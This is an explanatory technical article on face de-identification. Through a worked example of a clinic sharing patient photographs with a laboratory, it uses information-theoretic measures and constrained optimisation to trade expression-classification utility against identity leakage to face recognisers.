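# Hiding identity in shared images while keeping them useful for classification

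## Who shares what, and what must stay hidden

Identity masking means changing or withholding parts of a photograph so that software can still classify the picture but can no longer identify the person in it. Most researchers call it face de-identification. The software may classify by facial expression, age group or a medical sign. The threat is a face recognition model, which matches a face to a name. Blurring and pixelation, the oldest techniques, make a face harder to recognise but also destroy most of what a classifier needs. Newer techniques are more selective, but researchers have no agreed way to compare them. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers and counted over 60 datasets and 20 evaluation metrics.

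Suppose a clinic has face photographs of 1,000 patients, with several of each patient taken at successive visits. An outside laboratory has offered to build a classifier that tells a smile from a grimace, and may later build one that sorts faces by age group. The clinic is the *data owner*, which holds the images and decides what to release. The laboratory is the *recipient*. Sorting by expression is the *utility task*, the purpose for which the clinic shares the images. The patients agreed to research but not to letting a stranger learn that they attend this clinic, so their identities must stay hidden.

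### The recipient is also the possible attacker

Encryption protects the clinic's photographs from a thief who intercepts them, but not from the laboratory, which must decrypt them to do its work and then has the faces. Meden, Rot and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy–Enhancing Face Biometrics*, separate data security, which keeps strangers away from the data, from privacy enhancement, which limits what software can infer from the data once somebody has them. Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, make the same distinction in information-theoretic terms. In a secrecy problem, the information must be hidden from a wiretapper, while in a privacy problem it must be hidden from everyone, including the intended receiver. Some encryption schemes allow computation on encrypted data, but a person still cannot label the expression on an encrypted face,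 and Wen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Image Privacy Protection*, remark that full encryption defeats the purpose of ordinary photo sharing.

The laboratory need not be dishonest for this to matter. One curious employee is enough, or a later theft of the decrypted files. Apart from the released photographs, an attacker needs a recogniser and a collection of named faces to compare them with, and such collections are not hard to come by. Meden and colleagues recall the case of Clearview AI, a company that scraped face images from social media and built a system for matching a face to its owner's accounts. A cautious owner therefore assumes that the recipient has both. (A still more cautious one assumes an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the masking method and trains a recogniser on masked images; that assumption matters most when the owner tests a mask.)

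Masking a face also leaves other clues in the image. Wen and colleagues note that clothing, background and weather can reveal something about a person, and they warn that an attacker may combine a picture with data from elsewhere. The clinic would first have to crop its photographs to the face and remove file names and dates for any of what follows to be worth doing.

### How a face recogniser works

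The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the three parts of a face recogniser. A detector finds the face, centres it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 × 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network then turns the square into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, or template. A comparator compares two embeddings and returns a *similarity score*. A high score suggests that both photographs show the same person, but it is not a probability, and each developer uses a different scale.

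Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, show how a network comes to produce useful embeddings. Their network maps each image x to 128 numbers, f(x), scaled to length 1, so that every face becomes a point on a sphere. They trained it on triplets: an anchor photograph a, a second photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until, for as many triplets as possible,

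‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

Two photographs of one person must be closer together, by some margin, than photographs of two different people. The squared distance ranges from 0 for identical points to 4 for opposite ones. In one illustration with large changes in pose and lighting, a cut-off of 1.1 correctly classified every pair as the same person or different people.

Recognisers use these distances for verification and identification. Verification compares one face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. Identification, which is the threat to the clinic's patients, compares one face with many. The attacker takes a released photograph, the *probe*, and searches a *gallery* of known people for the nearest embedding. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that some gallery image will always be the nearest, even when the person in the probe is not in the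 gallery. Searches can limit these false matches with a *threshold*. In those that Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested (NPL, 2025), a candidate makes the list only if its similarity to the probe exceeds a set value. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more people who are in the gallery.

With good photographs, the best face recognition algorithms of 2023 succeeded in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots, according to the National Academies. Accuracy falls sharply when the photograph is poor, but degrading a clinic's photographs may not be enough to hide who is in them. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) reduced police mugshots to as little as 14 × 14 pixels, with about five pixels between the eyes, and searched for them among thousands of people. They first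 used a fixed threshold set on good photographs. As quality fell, the share of enrolled people that this method accepted as enrolled dropped below 2%. They then replaced the threshold with ten separately trained copies of one recogniser, and accepted a match only if all ten returned the same person. On the 14 × 14 images this produced a match for between 28% and 46% of enrolled people, depending on the gallery, and the match was right at least 97% of the time. The mugshots all showed Black men in controlled poses, so the percentages may not carry over to a clinic. But the tiny images still contained identifying information, and an owner who had tested them only with the fixed threshold would have thought them nearly safe.

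### Features, masks and the released image

An expression classifier takes the same input as a face recogniser and has much the same architecture, but it is trained on different labels. A recogniser learns from photographs labelled with names to give a person's smiling and frowning pictures nearly the same embedding. With expressions as the labels, a classifier learns to give every smiling person the same answer. Each network learns to ignore much of what the other depends on, and selective masking is possible only to that extent.

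Identity can't be fully separated from other facial attributes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), systems that verify identity may also estimate age, gender or emotional state when the same features help with both. Meden and colleagues write that a gender classifier may use both local detail, such as the shape of the eyes or mouth, and the geometry of the whole face. Wei and colleagues rank facial signals by how visible they are, from age and expression, which anyone can see, through gaze direction, to the pulse, which software recovers from tiny changes of skin colour in video. A mask that preserves one of these signals may remove another, so the owner has to specify the classification task before choosing a mask.

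A *feature* is any part of the image data that the owner can keep or hide. It comes in several sizes:

- a single pixel, of which a 112 × 112 image has 12,544;
- a region, such as the mouth or the strip around the eyes;
- one coordinate of an embedding, if the clinic sends lists of numbers in place of pictures. FaceNet's embedding has 128 of them.

One advantage of hiding pixels or regions is that a person can see what is missing. An embedding coordinate usually has no plain meaning, and Meden and colleagues note that the attributes inside embeddings are entangled, which makes it hard to remove one without affecting the rest.

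A *mask* is a rule that keeps some features and removes or distorts the others. In the simplest case, the mask m is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the original image X. The released image is Z = m ⊙ X, where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so a one keeps the pixel and a zero blacks it out. In *Adversarial Mask Generation for Preserving Visual Privacy*, Gupta, Jaiswal and colleagues train a network to produce such a grid for each image.

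U is the label of the utility task, here the expression, and S is the secret, here the patient's identity. *Utility* is how much information Z retains about U, and *leakage* is how much it retains about S. The letters X, U and S follow *Learning Representations for Utility and Privacy*, by Bertran, Martinez and colleagues. Other authors use the letters differently. Asoodeh and colleagues, for example, use X for the private data.

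### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory uses bits to measure how much information Z contains about S. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Shrink the clinic to four patients, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan, and suppose that a photograph is equally likely to show any of them. Two yes-or-no questions settle the name: is it Ana or Ben, and then which of the remaining pair? The uncertainty before anyone looks at the picture is therefore two bits. This quantity is the *entropy* of S:

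H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the person is s, and the sum runs over all patients. With four equally likely patients, the entropy is 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. If nearly all the photographs were of Ana, the entropy would be close to zero, because there would be little uncertainty about who was in a given photograph.

Now the clinic releases a version Z that shows only whether the person wears glasses. Ana and Ben do; Chloe and Dan do not. Whatever Z shows, two candidates remain, so the entropy that is left, H(S|Z), is one bit. *Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty:

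I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

Suppose Z shows only whether the person has a scar, and only Ana has one. A quarter of the time the picture is Ana's, and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise there are three candidates, which leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the leakage is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. That is less than in the glasses example, even though Ana has no anonymity left. Mutual information is an average, so it can be modest even when one patient is completely exposed.

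A blurred picture might resemble the right patient 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. This leaks only 0.64 bits, but an attacker who guesses by resemblance will be right more often than one who relies on the glasses or the scar.

| What the release shows | Leakage I(S;Z) | Attacker's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 25% |
| Glasses or no glasses | 1.00 bit | 50% |
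| Scar or no scar | 0.81 bits | 50% |
| Blurred face | 0.64 bits | 70% |
| Original photograph | 2.00 bits | 100% |

Bits and success rates can thus put the same releases in a different order, and an owner has reason to look at both.

Utility has the same form, I(U;Z). Suppose each of the four patients smiles in half of their photographs. A release that shows only whether the patient is smiling then carries one bit about U and nothing about S, which is ideal. Age group, however, is linked to identity. If Ana and Chloe are under 40 and the other two are over, any release that gives the age group correctly also halves the list of candidates, whatever mask is used. Bertran and colleagues proved a general bound: when the original photograph determines both labels, the leakage and the lost task information must add up to at least I(U;S), the information that the two labels share. This leakage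 matters less in a large pool. Among the clinic's 1,000 patients, identity amounts to almost 10 bits, and an even split by age reveals one of them, leaving 500 candidates.

Nobody can work out I(S;Z) for real photographs by counting cases, because there are too many possible images. *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) keeps mutual information as its measure of leakage and applies it to face recognition. Many experimenters instead report the *re-identification rate*, which *Attribute-preserving Face Dataset Anonymization via Latent Code Optimization* (2023) defines as the share of released images whose identity a recogniser still detects. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) similarly bases utility on accuracy, using the logarithm of the ratio of the classifier's accuracy to the accuracy of guessing without the image. A classifier that is right 90% of the time where guessing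 is right 50% of the time scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85.

### Training, running a fixed model, and labelling by hand

How useful the released images are depends on what the laboratory does with them, so a mask that works well for one purpose can be bad for another.

If the laboratory trains a new classifier, the masked images can look strange, as long as each image still matches its label. The clinic supplies the expression labels, so no human needs to be able to read the faces, and a strip of mouth on a black background might be enough. If the clinic masks every new photograph in the same way before classifying it, the classifier never has to process an unmasked face. If the classifier has to work on ordinary photographs, the masked images must resemble them, and the proper test is the one in *Attribute-preserving Face Dataset Anonymization via Latent Code Optimization*, which trains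 on the altered images and measures accuracy on real ones.

A laboratory that will not change its existing classifier needs images of the kind that classifier expects. The mouth on a black background could fail here, because the network has never seen images like it. Bertran and colleagues treat this case separately and require the altered image to go straight into the existing model. In their demonstration, they hid whether a person was smiling while keeping the image useful for classifying gender. The existing gender detector went from 94.2% to 91.2% on men and from 94.5% to 96.1% on women, while smile detection fell from above 90% to 54% and 60%, close to chance. For a fixed model, Wei and colleagues measure utility as the agreement between its outputs before and after the alteration. This requires no hand-made labels, but it also counts as agreement any mistake the model makes on both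 the original and the masked image. The score is also weak evidence of whether the images would be useful for training.

Human annotators, however, must be able to see the expression, so embeddings are useless to them and heavy distortion makes labelling harder. Meden and colleagues distinguish protection against machines from protection against human observers. Faint adversarial noise can stop a recogniser from identifying a face that remains just as clear to people, including an annotator who knows the patient. Gupta and colleagues propose showing only the pixels the task needs, for annotation as well as for training. This hides more from such an annotator but may make the labels less reliable.

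A clinic may want annotators to label its photographs this year and a classifier trained on them next year, and be tempted to make a separate mask for each purpose. If the same recipient gets both versions of a photograph, the relevant leakage is that of the pair, I(S;Z₁,Z₂), which is never smaller than the leakage of either version alone. If one version shows the patient's glasses and the other shows whether the patient is under 40, the two together could identify a single person even though each seems harmless alone.

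## Stating the choice of mask as a constrained optimisation problem

The clinic wants a mask that keeps a lot of task information, I(U;Z), and little identity information, I(S;Z), but blacking out the eyes reduces both. One approach is to set a limit on I(S;Z) and look for the mask with the highest I(U;Z) within that limit.

### Minimising the loss within a budget

Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Learned Representations for Information Obfuscation and Inference*, treat the sharing of face images as a problem of this kind. In the form that Bertran and colleagues give it, the owner has to

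minimise I(U;X|Z) subject to I(S;Z) ≤ k

The search covers all the ways of turning a photograph X into a release Z. The lost task information, I(U;X|Z), is what the original photograph would add about the patient's expression U for somebody who already had the masked photograph Z. The *privacy budget* k is the most leakage, in bits, that the clinic will accept, and the clinic must choose it before the search begins.

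Both quantities are average distances between two sets of probabilities. Leakage compares the attacker's probabilities for each name before and after seeing Z. In the clinic of four patients, every name starts at 1/4. If the release shows a scar, Ana's probability rises to 1, a change of log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. If it shows no scar, the probability of each of the other three rises to 1/3, a change of log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/4) ≈ 0.415 bits. The scar appears a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 ≈ 0.81 bits, the same leakage found by subtracting entropies. The lost task information compares the expression probabilities given the original photograph with those given the masked one. Neural classifiers output probabilities like these, so this version of the formula is convenient for training.

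Minimising the loss amounts to maximising what remains. The mask makes Z out of X, perhaps with some random noise, so Z adds nothing about expression for somebody who already has X, and I(U;Z|X) = 0. The total information that X and Z contain about U is the same whichever of them comes first:

I(U;X) + I(U;Z|X) = I(U;Z) + I(U;X|Z)

Without the zero term, this becomes

I(U;X|Z) = I(U;X) − I(U;Z)

I(U;X) depends only on the original photographs, so it is the same for every mask. If a clear photograph carries 1 bit about expression and a mask preserves 0.8 bits, the loss is 0.2 bits. Any reduction in this loss requires an equal increase in I(U;Z).

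The proof fails if the clinic uses its own records to choose the mask. If it puts a square mask on smiling patients and a round one on the rest, the shape reveals the label even where the photograph is unreadable, and I(U;Z|X) is no longer zero. A mask that varied with the patient's name would reveal identity in the same way. Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar (2017), in *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms*, allow for such cases by letting the release depend on an observation that may include the sensitive data, the useful data or both.

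The formula also does not require Z to be a picture, so the clinic could solve the problem as written by releasing one word per photograph, "smile" or "grimace". That word would preserve all the task information and reveal only as much about identity as the expression does, but the laboratory would have no images to train on. The clinic therefore has to restrict the search to usable releases, such as photographs with some regions blacked out.

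The budget limits only the average leakage. Bertran and colleagues prove that, for any budget k, some release meets it while losing at most a fraction 1 − k/I(S;X) of the task information. For a closely related problem, Asoodeh and colleagues describe a release of this type, which publishes the original image with a fixed probability and a blank otherwise. In a clinic of 1,000 patients, where a clear photograph carries almost 10 bits of identity, a budget of 1 bit would let the clinic publish one photograph in ten unaltered. The average leakage would be within budget, but a tenth of the photographs would have no protection. Bertran and colleagues list the reliance on averages among the limitations of their approach. Random publication is still a good baseline, because a mask that leaks 1 bit and loses more than 90% of the task information is worse than publishing one photograph in ten at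 random.

### The reverse problem and the privacy funnel

A laboratory may tell the clinic that its classifier is worthless below a certain accuracy. The clinic can then fix the utility and ask how little it could leak:

minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(U;Z) ≥ r

Wang and colleagues use this direction, treating the least possible leakage as a function of the distortion the recipient will tolerate. When H(U|Z), the remaining uncertainty about the label, measures the distortion, a ceiling on distortion is equivalent to a floor on I(U;Z). An owner who has promised patients a certain level of protection needs the budget form. The reverse form suits a negotiation because it shows the clinic the least leakage that would meet the laboratory's requirement, and the clinic can still refuse.

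Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, pose a problem that looks almost identical:

minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R

This formulation, the *privacy funnel*, differs in that it measures utility as information about the whole of X rather than about a particular task. It makes sense when the owner does not know what the recipient will do with the data. It would suit the clinic poorly, because details of the wall behind the patient count towards utility as much as the shape of the mouth does. A release that showed only the wall might satisfy the requirement and be useless for sorting expressions. *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* swaps the objective and the constraint, maximising I(X;Z) while keeping I(S;Z) below a limit. According to Asoodeh and colleagues, the two versions describe the same trade-off: if R bits of utility require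 at least k bits of leakage, then limiting leakage to k bits allows at most R bits of utility.

The funnel is hard to solve exactly. The set of releases that satisfy I(X;Z) ≥ R is not convex, so a mixture of two acceptable releases may be unacceptable, and a search that improves the release step by step can stop before reaching the best one. Makhdoumi and colleagues use a greedy method on data with a limited number of possible values. They start by releasing X unchanged, then repeatedly merge two values of the release, which might put two age groups under a single label. Each time they choose the merger that removes the most information about S, and they stop when any further merger would take I(X;Z) below R. Choosing the best merger at each step does not guarantee the best final release. They also ran the procedure with the opposite aim, to find leaky releases with the same I(X;Z). On US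 census records, with age group and income as the secret, the two sets of releases differed in how much they leaked, so an owner who fixes only the utility may reveal more than necessary.

### A toy selection

Suppose the clinic divides each face photograph into five regions and scores each region separately for utility and leakage. The scores are in points, not bits, and we assume for now that they add across regions.

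| Region | Utility | Leakage | Utility per point of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Eyes | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Hair | 2.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Skin texture | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The numbers are made up, but the contrast between mouth and eyes has some basis. *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021) reports that covering the eyes lowers face recognisers' accuracy a good deal, while covering the mouth lowers it only a little. Studies of human viewers reviewed in *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion* (2018) found that the mouth and eyes are both important for recognising expressions.

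With a budget of 5, the best selection is mouth and skin, which has a utility of 9 and uses the whole budget. Raising the budget to 6 changes the best selection to mouth and eyes, which has a utility of 11. The eyes replace the skin rather than being added to the previous selection, and a clinic that had already released the mouth-and-skin version could not take the skin back.

A greedy method that takes regions in order of their ratio of utility to leakage can miss the best choice. At budget 5, it takes the mouth first. The eyes come next but would bring total leakage to 6, so it skips them and takes the hair, which brings the total to 3. Neither the skin nor the background fits in the remaining 2 points, so the method stops with a utility of 7.2 instead of 9. It falls short because it takes the hair, which has a better ratio than the skin but leaves part of the budget unused.

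This is the *knapsack problem* of choosing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) describes it as a well-known NP-hard problem, which means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A naive search would try every combination. Five regions have 32, but the pixels of a 112 × 112 image have 2 to the power of 12,544, a number with 3,777 digits. One way to shorten the search is to consider only *Pareto-optimal* selections, those that no other selection beats on one score without doing worse on the other. The toy problem has nine, counting the empty selection. When the leakage scores are small whole numbers, as they are here, a program can build up the best selection for each budget one item at a time, even for thousands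 of items, so additive scores are not the main difficulty.

### A hard limit or a price on leakage

Instead of a limit, the owner can put a price on leakage. The owner picks a weight λ and looks for the selection with the highest value of

utility − λ × leakage

When scores add up, this is easy to solve by keeping every region whose ratio is above λ and dropping the rest. But no value of λ selects only the mouth and skin. The skin stays in only if λ is below 1, and then the eyes and hair, with ratios of 1.2 and 1.1, stay in too. The method therefore misses some of the nine Pareto-optimal selections.

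| Regions kept | Utility | Leakage | Weights at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | above 5 |
| Mouth | 5 | 1 | 1.2 to 5 |
| Mouth, hair | 7.2 | 3 | no weight |
| Mouth, skin | 9 | 5 | no weight |
| Mouth, eyes | 11 | 6 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Mouth, skin, hair | 11.2 | 7 | no weight |
| Mouth, eyes, hair | 13.2 | 8 | 1 to 1.1 |
| Mouth, eyes, skin | 15 | 10 | no weight |
| Mouth, eyes, skin, hair | 17.2 | 12 | 0 to 1 |

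As λ falls past 1.2, the leakage jumps from 1 to 6. A clinic with a leakage budget of 5 that tried every weight would therefore have to choose the mouth alone, at a utility of 5, which is worse than the greedy result. Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues (2019), in *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, call solutions that some set of weights can reach *supported* and the others *unsupported*. On a graph of utility against leakage, an unsupported selection lies below a straight line joining two supported ones. Mouth and skin, for example, has a utility of 9 at a leakage of 5, where the line from mouth alone to mouth and eyes reaches 9.8.

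The clinic could reach that 9.8 on average by choosing at random between two releases, which Asoodeh and colleagues show averages both their utility and their leakage. If the clinic releases the mouth and eyes for 80% of photographs and the mouth alone for the other 20%, the average leakage is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. But every photograph that shows the eyes exceeds the limit, and the clinic has several photographs of each patient. If a patient has three photographs, the chance that at least one shows the eyes is 99.2%. Randomising therefore makes the weighted method suitable only if the owner accepts a limit on average leakage.

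Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed weights for any requirement that is not negotiable. They object first to the gap just described, which can occur in any non-convex problem, and training a neural network usually is one. Their second objection is that a weight has no meaning of its own, so the owner has to train with one weight, measure the result and try again. In their example, which required half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding a suitable weight took seven training runs. They also object that a weight makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. If a clinic raises k from 5 to 6, anybody can see that it has weakened the protection. Reducing λ from 1.3 to 1.15 looks like routine tuning, but it has a larger effect, raising leakage from 1 to 6.

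Hamm (2016), in *Minimax Filter*, considered a hard limit for a similar privacy problem but chose the weighted sum, also to save computation. One standard way of enforcing the limit solves the weighted problem repeatedly with a changing weight, so solving it once takes less work. This helps an owner who would accept any reasonable compromise, but an owner with a particular k has to repeat the training anyway. An early experiment by Bertran and colleagues, who used a fixed weight before they adopted a budget, suggests that the result can be sensitive to small changes in the weight. When they raised the weight on privacy from 0.30 to 0.35, recognition of the people they wanted to hide fell from 86.1% to 15.3%.

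Their later method keeps the convenience of a single formula to minimise but builds the budget into it:

I(U;X|Z) + λ × max{I(S;Z) − k, 0}²

Up to the budget, the second term is zero. Above it, the penalty grows with the square of the excess. In the toy problem with k = 5, mouth and skin is exactly on the limit and keeps its full score of 9. Mouth and eyes is 1 point over and scores 11 − λ, while mouth, eyes and hair is 3 points over and scores 13.2 − 9λ. Any λ above 2 makes mouth and skin the best selection. The weight still has to be large enough, since at λ = 1 mouth and eyes scores highest, with 10. But the owner no longer has to find a range of values that may be narrow or may not exist. This is a classical penalty, which applies only to violations, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism.

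A squared penalty does not enforce the limit k exactly. The penalty is close to zero when leakage is only slightly above k, so a filter that can adjust its leakage smoothly will usually end up there. If an extra point of leakage adds 1.2 points of utility, the best excess is 1.2/(2λ), or 0.06 points at λ = 10. To compensate, the owner can raise λ further or train with a k slightly below the real limit.

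### Why real features do not add up

Adding the scores assumes that each region contributes the same amount whatever else is visible. This is rarely true of a face, because some regions carry overlapping information. *The role of eyebrows in identifying faces with sunglasses* (Or, Ang and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that eyebrows help people identify a face especially when something covers the eyes, and refers to a 2003 study in *Perception*. The claim concerns human viewers, but a recogniser trained on faces with hidden eyes may well use the brows in a similar way.

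Suppose the eyes alone leak 5 points, the brows alone leak 5, and the two together leak 6. Adding the separate scores gives 10, an overestimate that could lead a clinic to hide more than it needs to. It is more dangerous to measure each region by hiding it and seeing how much the leakage falls. The eyes then score 1, because the brows still identify the patient, and the brows score 1 for the same reason, so both look harmless. Occlusion experiments measure regions in this way. Their finding that recognisers still work well when the mouth is covered may only show that the rest of the face was enough, and the mouth on its own could still reveal a lot.

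Other features identify someone only in combination. Suppose Ana has a scar on her left cheek, Ben has an identical one on his right, and the clinic's camera software mirrors half of the photographs at random. A scar on the left of the picture is then equally likely to belong to either of them. A sign on the wall behind the patient shows whether the picture is mirrored, but not who is in it. The cheek and the sign each leak 0 bits about the patient's identity when scored separately, but together they leak 1 bit, which is enough to tell Ana from Ben. Scoring each region separately would therefore miss this leak.

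Utility has the same complications. The mouth and the eyes both change in a smile, so one may make the other partly redundant. If the pair were worth 8 points of utility instead of 11, mouth and skin would be the best selection at budget 6 as well as at budget 5. The constraint I(S;Z) ≤ k accounts for all this because it applies to the complete release. The clinic therefore has to measure whole masks and can no longer solve the problem by sorting or packing individual regions.

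### How far greedy selection can be trusted

Krause and Horvitz (2008), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy and Personalization*, studied how to select features that interact. Their data came from web searches, not images. A search engine can predict which page a user wants more accurately if it has personal attributes, such as the user's region or whether the user has made the same query before, but each attribute also helps to identify the user. They measured utility as the drop in entropy about the page the user would choose. For the risk of identification, they preferred the attacker's chance of guessing the right person to a measure in bits, because one bit matters little when it cuts a billion candidates to half a billion but identifies the user when it cuts two candidates to one.

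Finding the set of attributes with the highest utility minus λ times cost is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

The guarantee an efficient algorithm can offer depends on how the features interact. Utility often has diminishing returns, called *submodularity* in mathematics, meaning that an attribute adds less when the engine already has many others. When a score is submodular, starts at zero and never falls as attributes are added, a greedy method that picks a fixed number of attributes, always taking the one that adds most, achieves at least 63% of the best score for that number. This might apply to a clinic that wanted the ten most useful regions and did not care about leakage. Once the score subtracts a penalty for leakage, an extra attribute can lower it, and the guarantee no longer applies. Hamm later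 wrote that Krause and Horvitz showed greedy selection to be near-optimal, but left out the condition that extra attributes must never lower the score.

For the full trade-off they used a local search, which adds or removes one attribute at a time as long as the score improves appreciably. It guarantees roughly a third of the best score, provided that the score is never negative and that leakage accelerates, meaning each attribute reveals more when the attacker already has others. Leakage did accelerate in their search data, but it may not for faces. Once the eyes are visible, the brows add less leakage than they would alone, which is the opposite of what the guarantee requires, so a clinic can't assume that even the one-third guarantee holds.

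The experiment covered 247,684 queries by 9,523 volunteers, with a weight that Krause and Horvitz derived from a survey of more than 1,400 people. The local search chose eight attributes and scored 0.90. A plausible hand-picked set of four search statistics, such as whether the query came during working hours and which top-level domain (.com or .edu, for example) it came from, scored 0.57. Another hand-picked set, all the topics a user had ever shown interest in, scored −1.73. Each topic was a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether the user had visited a sports site, but the whole profile was often unique to one person.

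These guarantees do not cover a hard budget. *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (Krause and Horvitz, 2010) suggests handling one by solving the weighted problem for many values of λ and keeping the most useful result that respects the limit, but notes that its proof covers only the weighted version. In the toy problem with a budget of 5, this procedure finds only the mouth and gets 5 of a possible 9 points. With only five regions, the clinic would be safer making all 32 masks, training a recogniser and an expression classifier on each, and choosing directly among the results.

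## Finding features that serve both the task and identification

The task and identification conflict for two reasons, and a better mask can remove only part of the conflict. The first is *label overlap*, where the task label U and the identity S are statistically linked, so the correct label itself narrows down the candidates. For example, sorting the clinic's patients by age group reveals something about who they are even if the laboratory never sees a face. The second is *pixel overlap*, where the same part of the picture contains information about both U and S, even if the two are independent. If every patient smiles in half of their photographs, the label "smile" doesn't help identify anyone, but the shape of the mouth that shows the smile also helps to tell one patient from another.

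A patient's sex is the same in every photograph, and so is their age group if the study is short. Identity therefore determines the label, and the mutual information between them, I(U;S), equals the label's full entropy, H(U). Expression changes between photographs, so I(U;S) can be zero, but a patient in constant pain may grimace in nearly every one, which links expression to identity. The clinic can weaken that link by releasing equal numbers of smiling and grimacing photographs of each patient, but it can't balance sex in this way.

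Face recognisers retain some of these fixed traits. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019) measures how much the features inside two recognition networks reveal about identity, age, sex and head angle. During training, the features came to reveal more about identity and less about the other three. In the final layer of the trained networks, age was the most relevant to identity, followed by sex and then head angle, which changes between pictures much as expression does.

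The clearest evidence on pixel overlap comes from human viewers. In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) had 45 students memorise ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group then named the faces, another judged their sex, and a third judged whether they were expressive. The students saw each face through randomly placed holes in a grey mask, and the experimenters adjusted the number of holes until answers were right 75% of the time. A region counted as useful if it was visible more often when answers were right than when they were wrong. The students used the eyes, mouth and chin to identify a face, but mainly the mouth to judge expression.

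People needed 15 holes on average to judge expression and 33 to name the face. The 75% accuracy target is much harder to reach for naming, because a guess is right half the time for expression but only a tenth of the time for ten names. A mask with 15 holes may therefore still reveal who somebody is.

The amount of pixel overlap also depends on which expressions the laboratory wants to classify. *Diagnostic Features of Emotional Expressions Are Processed Preferentially* (Scheller, Büchel and Gamer, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which people recognised happiness best from the mouth and fear best from the eyes. A clinic that added fear to its labels would probably have to show more of the eyes, which also identify people.

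### A lower limit on leakage plus loss

Bertran and colleagues state a limit that applies to every possible release Z of a photograph X:

I(S;Z) + I(U;X|Z) ≥ I(U;S) − I(U;S|X)

The left-hand side contains the leakage and the lost task information. The right-hand side is the label overlap, I(U;S), minus any link between label and identity that remains once the original photograph is known. If the photograph determines either the label or the identity, no link remains and the right-hand side is I(U;S). If the photographs are too dark to reveal either, the two terms on the right cancel and the limit is zero, as expected, because blacking out such a photograph leaks nothing and loses no task information.

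The limit takes two steps to derive. Suppose somebody has the release and then learns the label. The two together reveal at least as much about identity as the label does alone:

I(S;Z) + I(U;S|Z) ≥ I(U;S)

The term I(U;S|Z) is the link between label and identity that remains for somebody who has Z. By symmetry, it is also what the patient's name would add about the label. The name cannot add more than the name and the original photograph would add together. The photograph adds I(U;X|Z), and after that the name adds I(U;S|X), so

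I(U;S|Z) ≤ I(U;X|Z) + I(U;S|X)

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives the limit. The second step holds only if, as before, the clinic makes Z from the photograph and not from its records. The derivation does not depend on the type of mask or the attacker's skill.

Suppose a clinic has eight patients who are equally likely to appear in a photograph, four of them under 40 and four over. Identity amounts to 3 bits and age group to 1 bit. The patient's name determines the age group, so I(U;S) is 1 bit. We assume that the photographs show age clearly. If the release preserves the whole age label, the lost information is zero and the leakage must be at least 1 bit. Knowing the age group raises an attacker's chance of guessing the name from one in eight to one in four. With four age bands of two patients each, the minimum leakage would be 2 bits and the attacker would be right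 half the time.

The clinic can leak less by accepting a less accurate label. Suppose it publishes only the age group and deliberately gives the wrong one 10% of the time. The release then carries 0.53 bits about age and leaks 0.53 bits about identity. It loses 0.47 bits of task information, so leakage and loss still add up to 1 bit. The attacker's best guess is now right 22.5% of the time instead of 25%, which is a small improvement in privacy.

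These examples reach the limit because they release only a label. A masked photograph that shows age through wrinkles and grey hair will usually leak more, since patients in the same age group have different wrinkles. Hiding those differences is worthwhile, but no mask can hide the age group from a laboratory that needs to classify by it.

### Independent labels that share pixels

A release can sometimes convey expression without revealing anything about identity. *On Perfect Obfuscation* (2020) studies when a release can be informative about a useful attribute U without changing the probabilities of a sensitive attribute S. If expression is independent of identity and the photograph shows it clearly, publishing only the word "smile" or "grimace" achieves this, but a mask that can only keep or hide pixels may not.

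Suppose four of the eight patients have thin lips and four have full lips, and expression shows only in the mouth. Each patient smiles in half of their photographs. A mask that keeps the mouth preserves 1 bit about expression but leaks 1 bit about identity, while a mask that hides it leaks nothing but loses that bit about expression. Either way, leakage and loss add up to 1 bit, the same total as for the age label.

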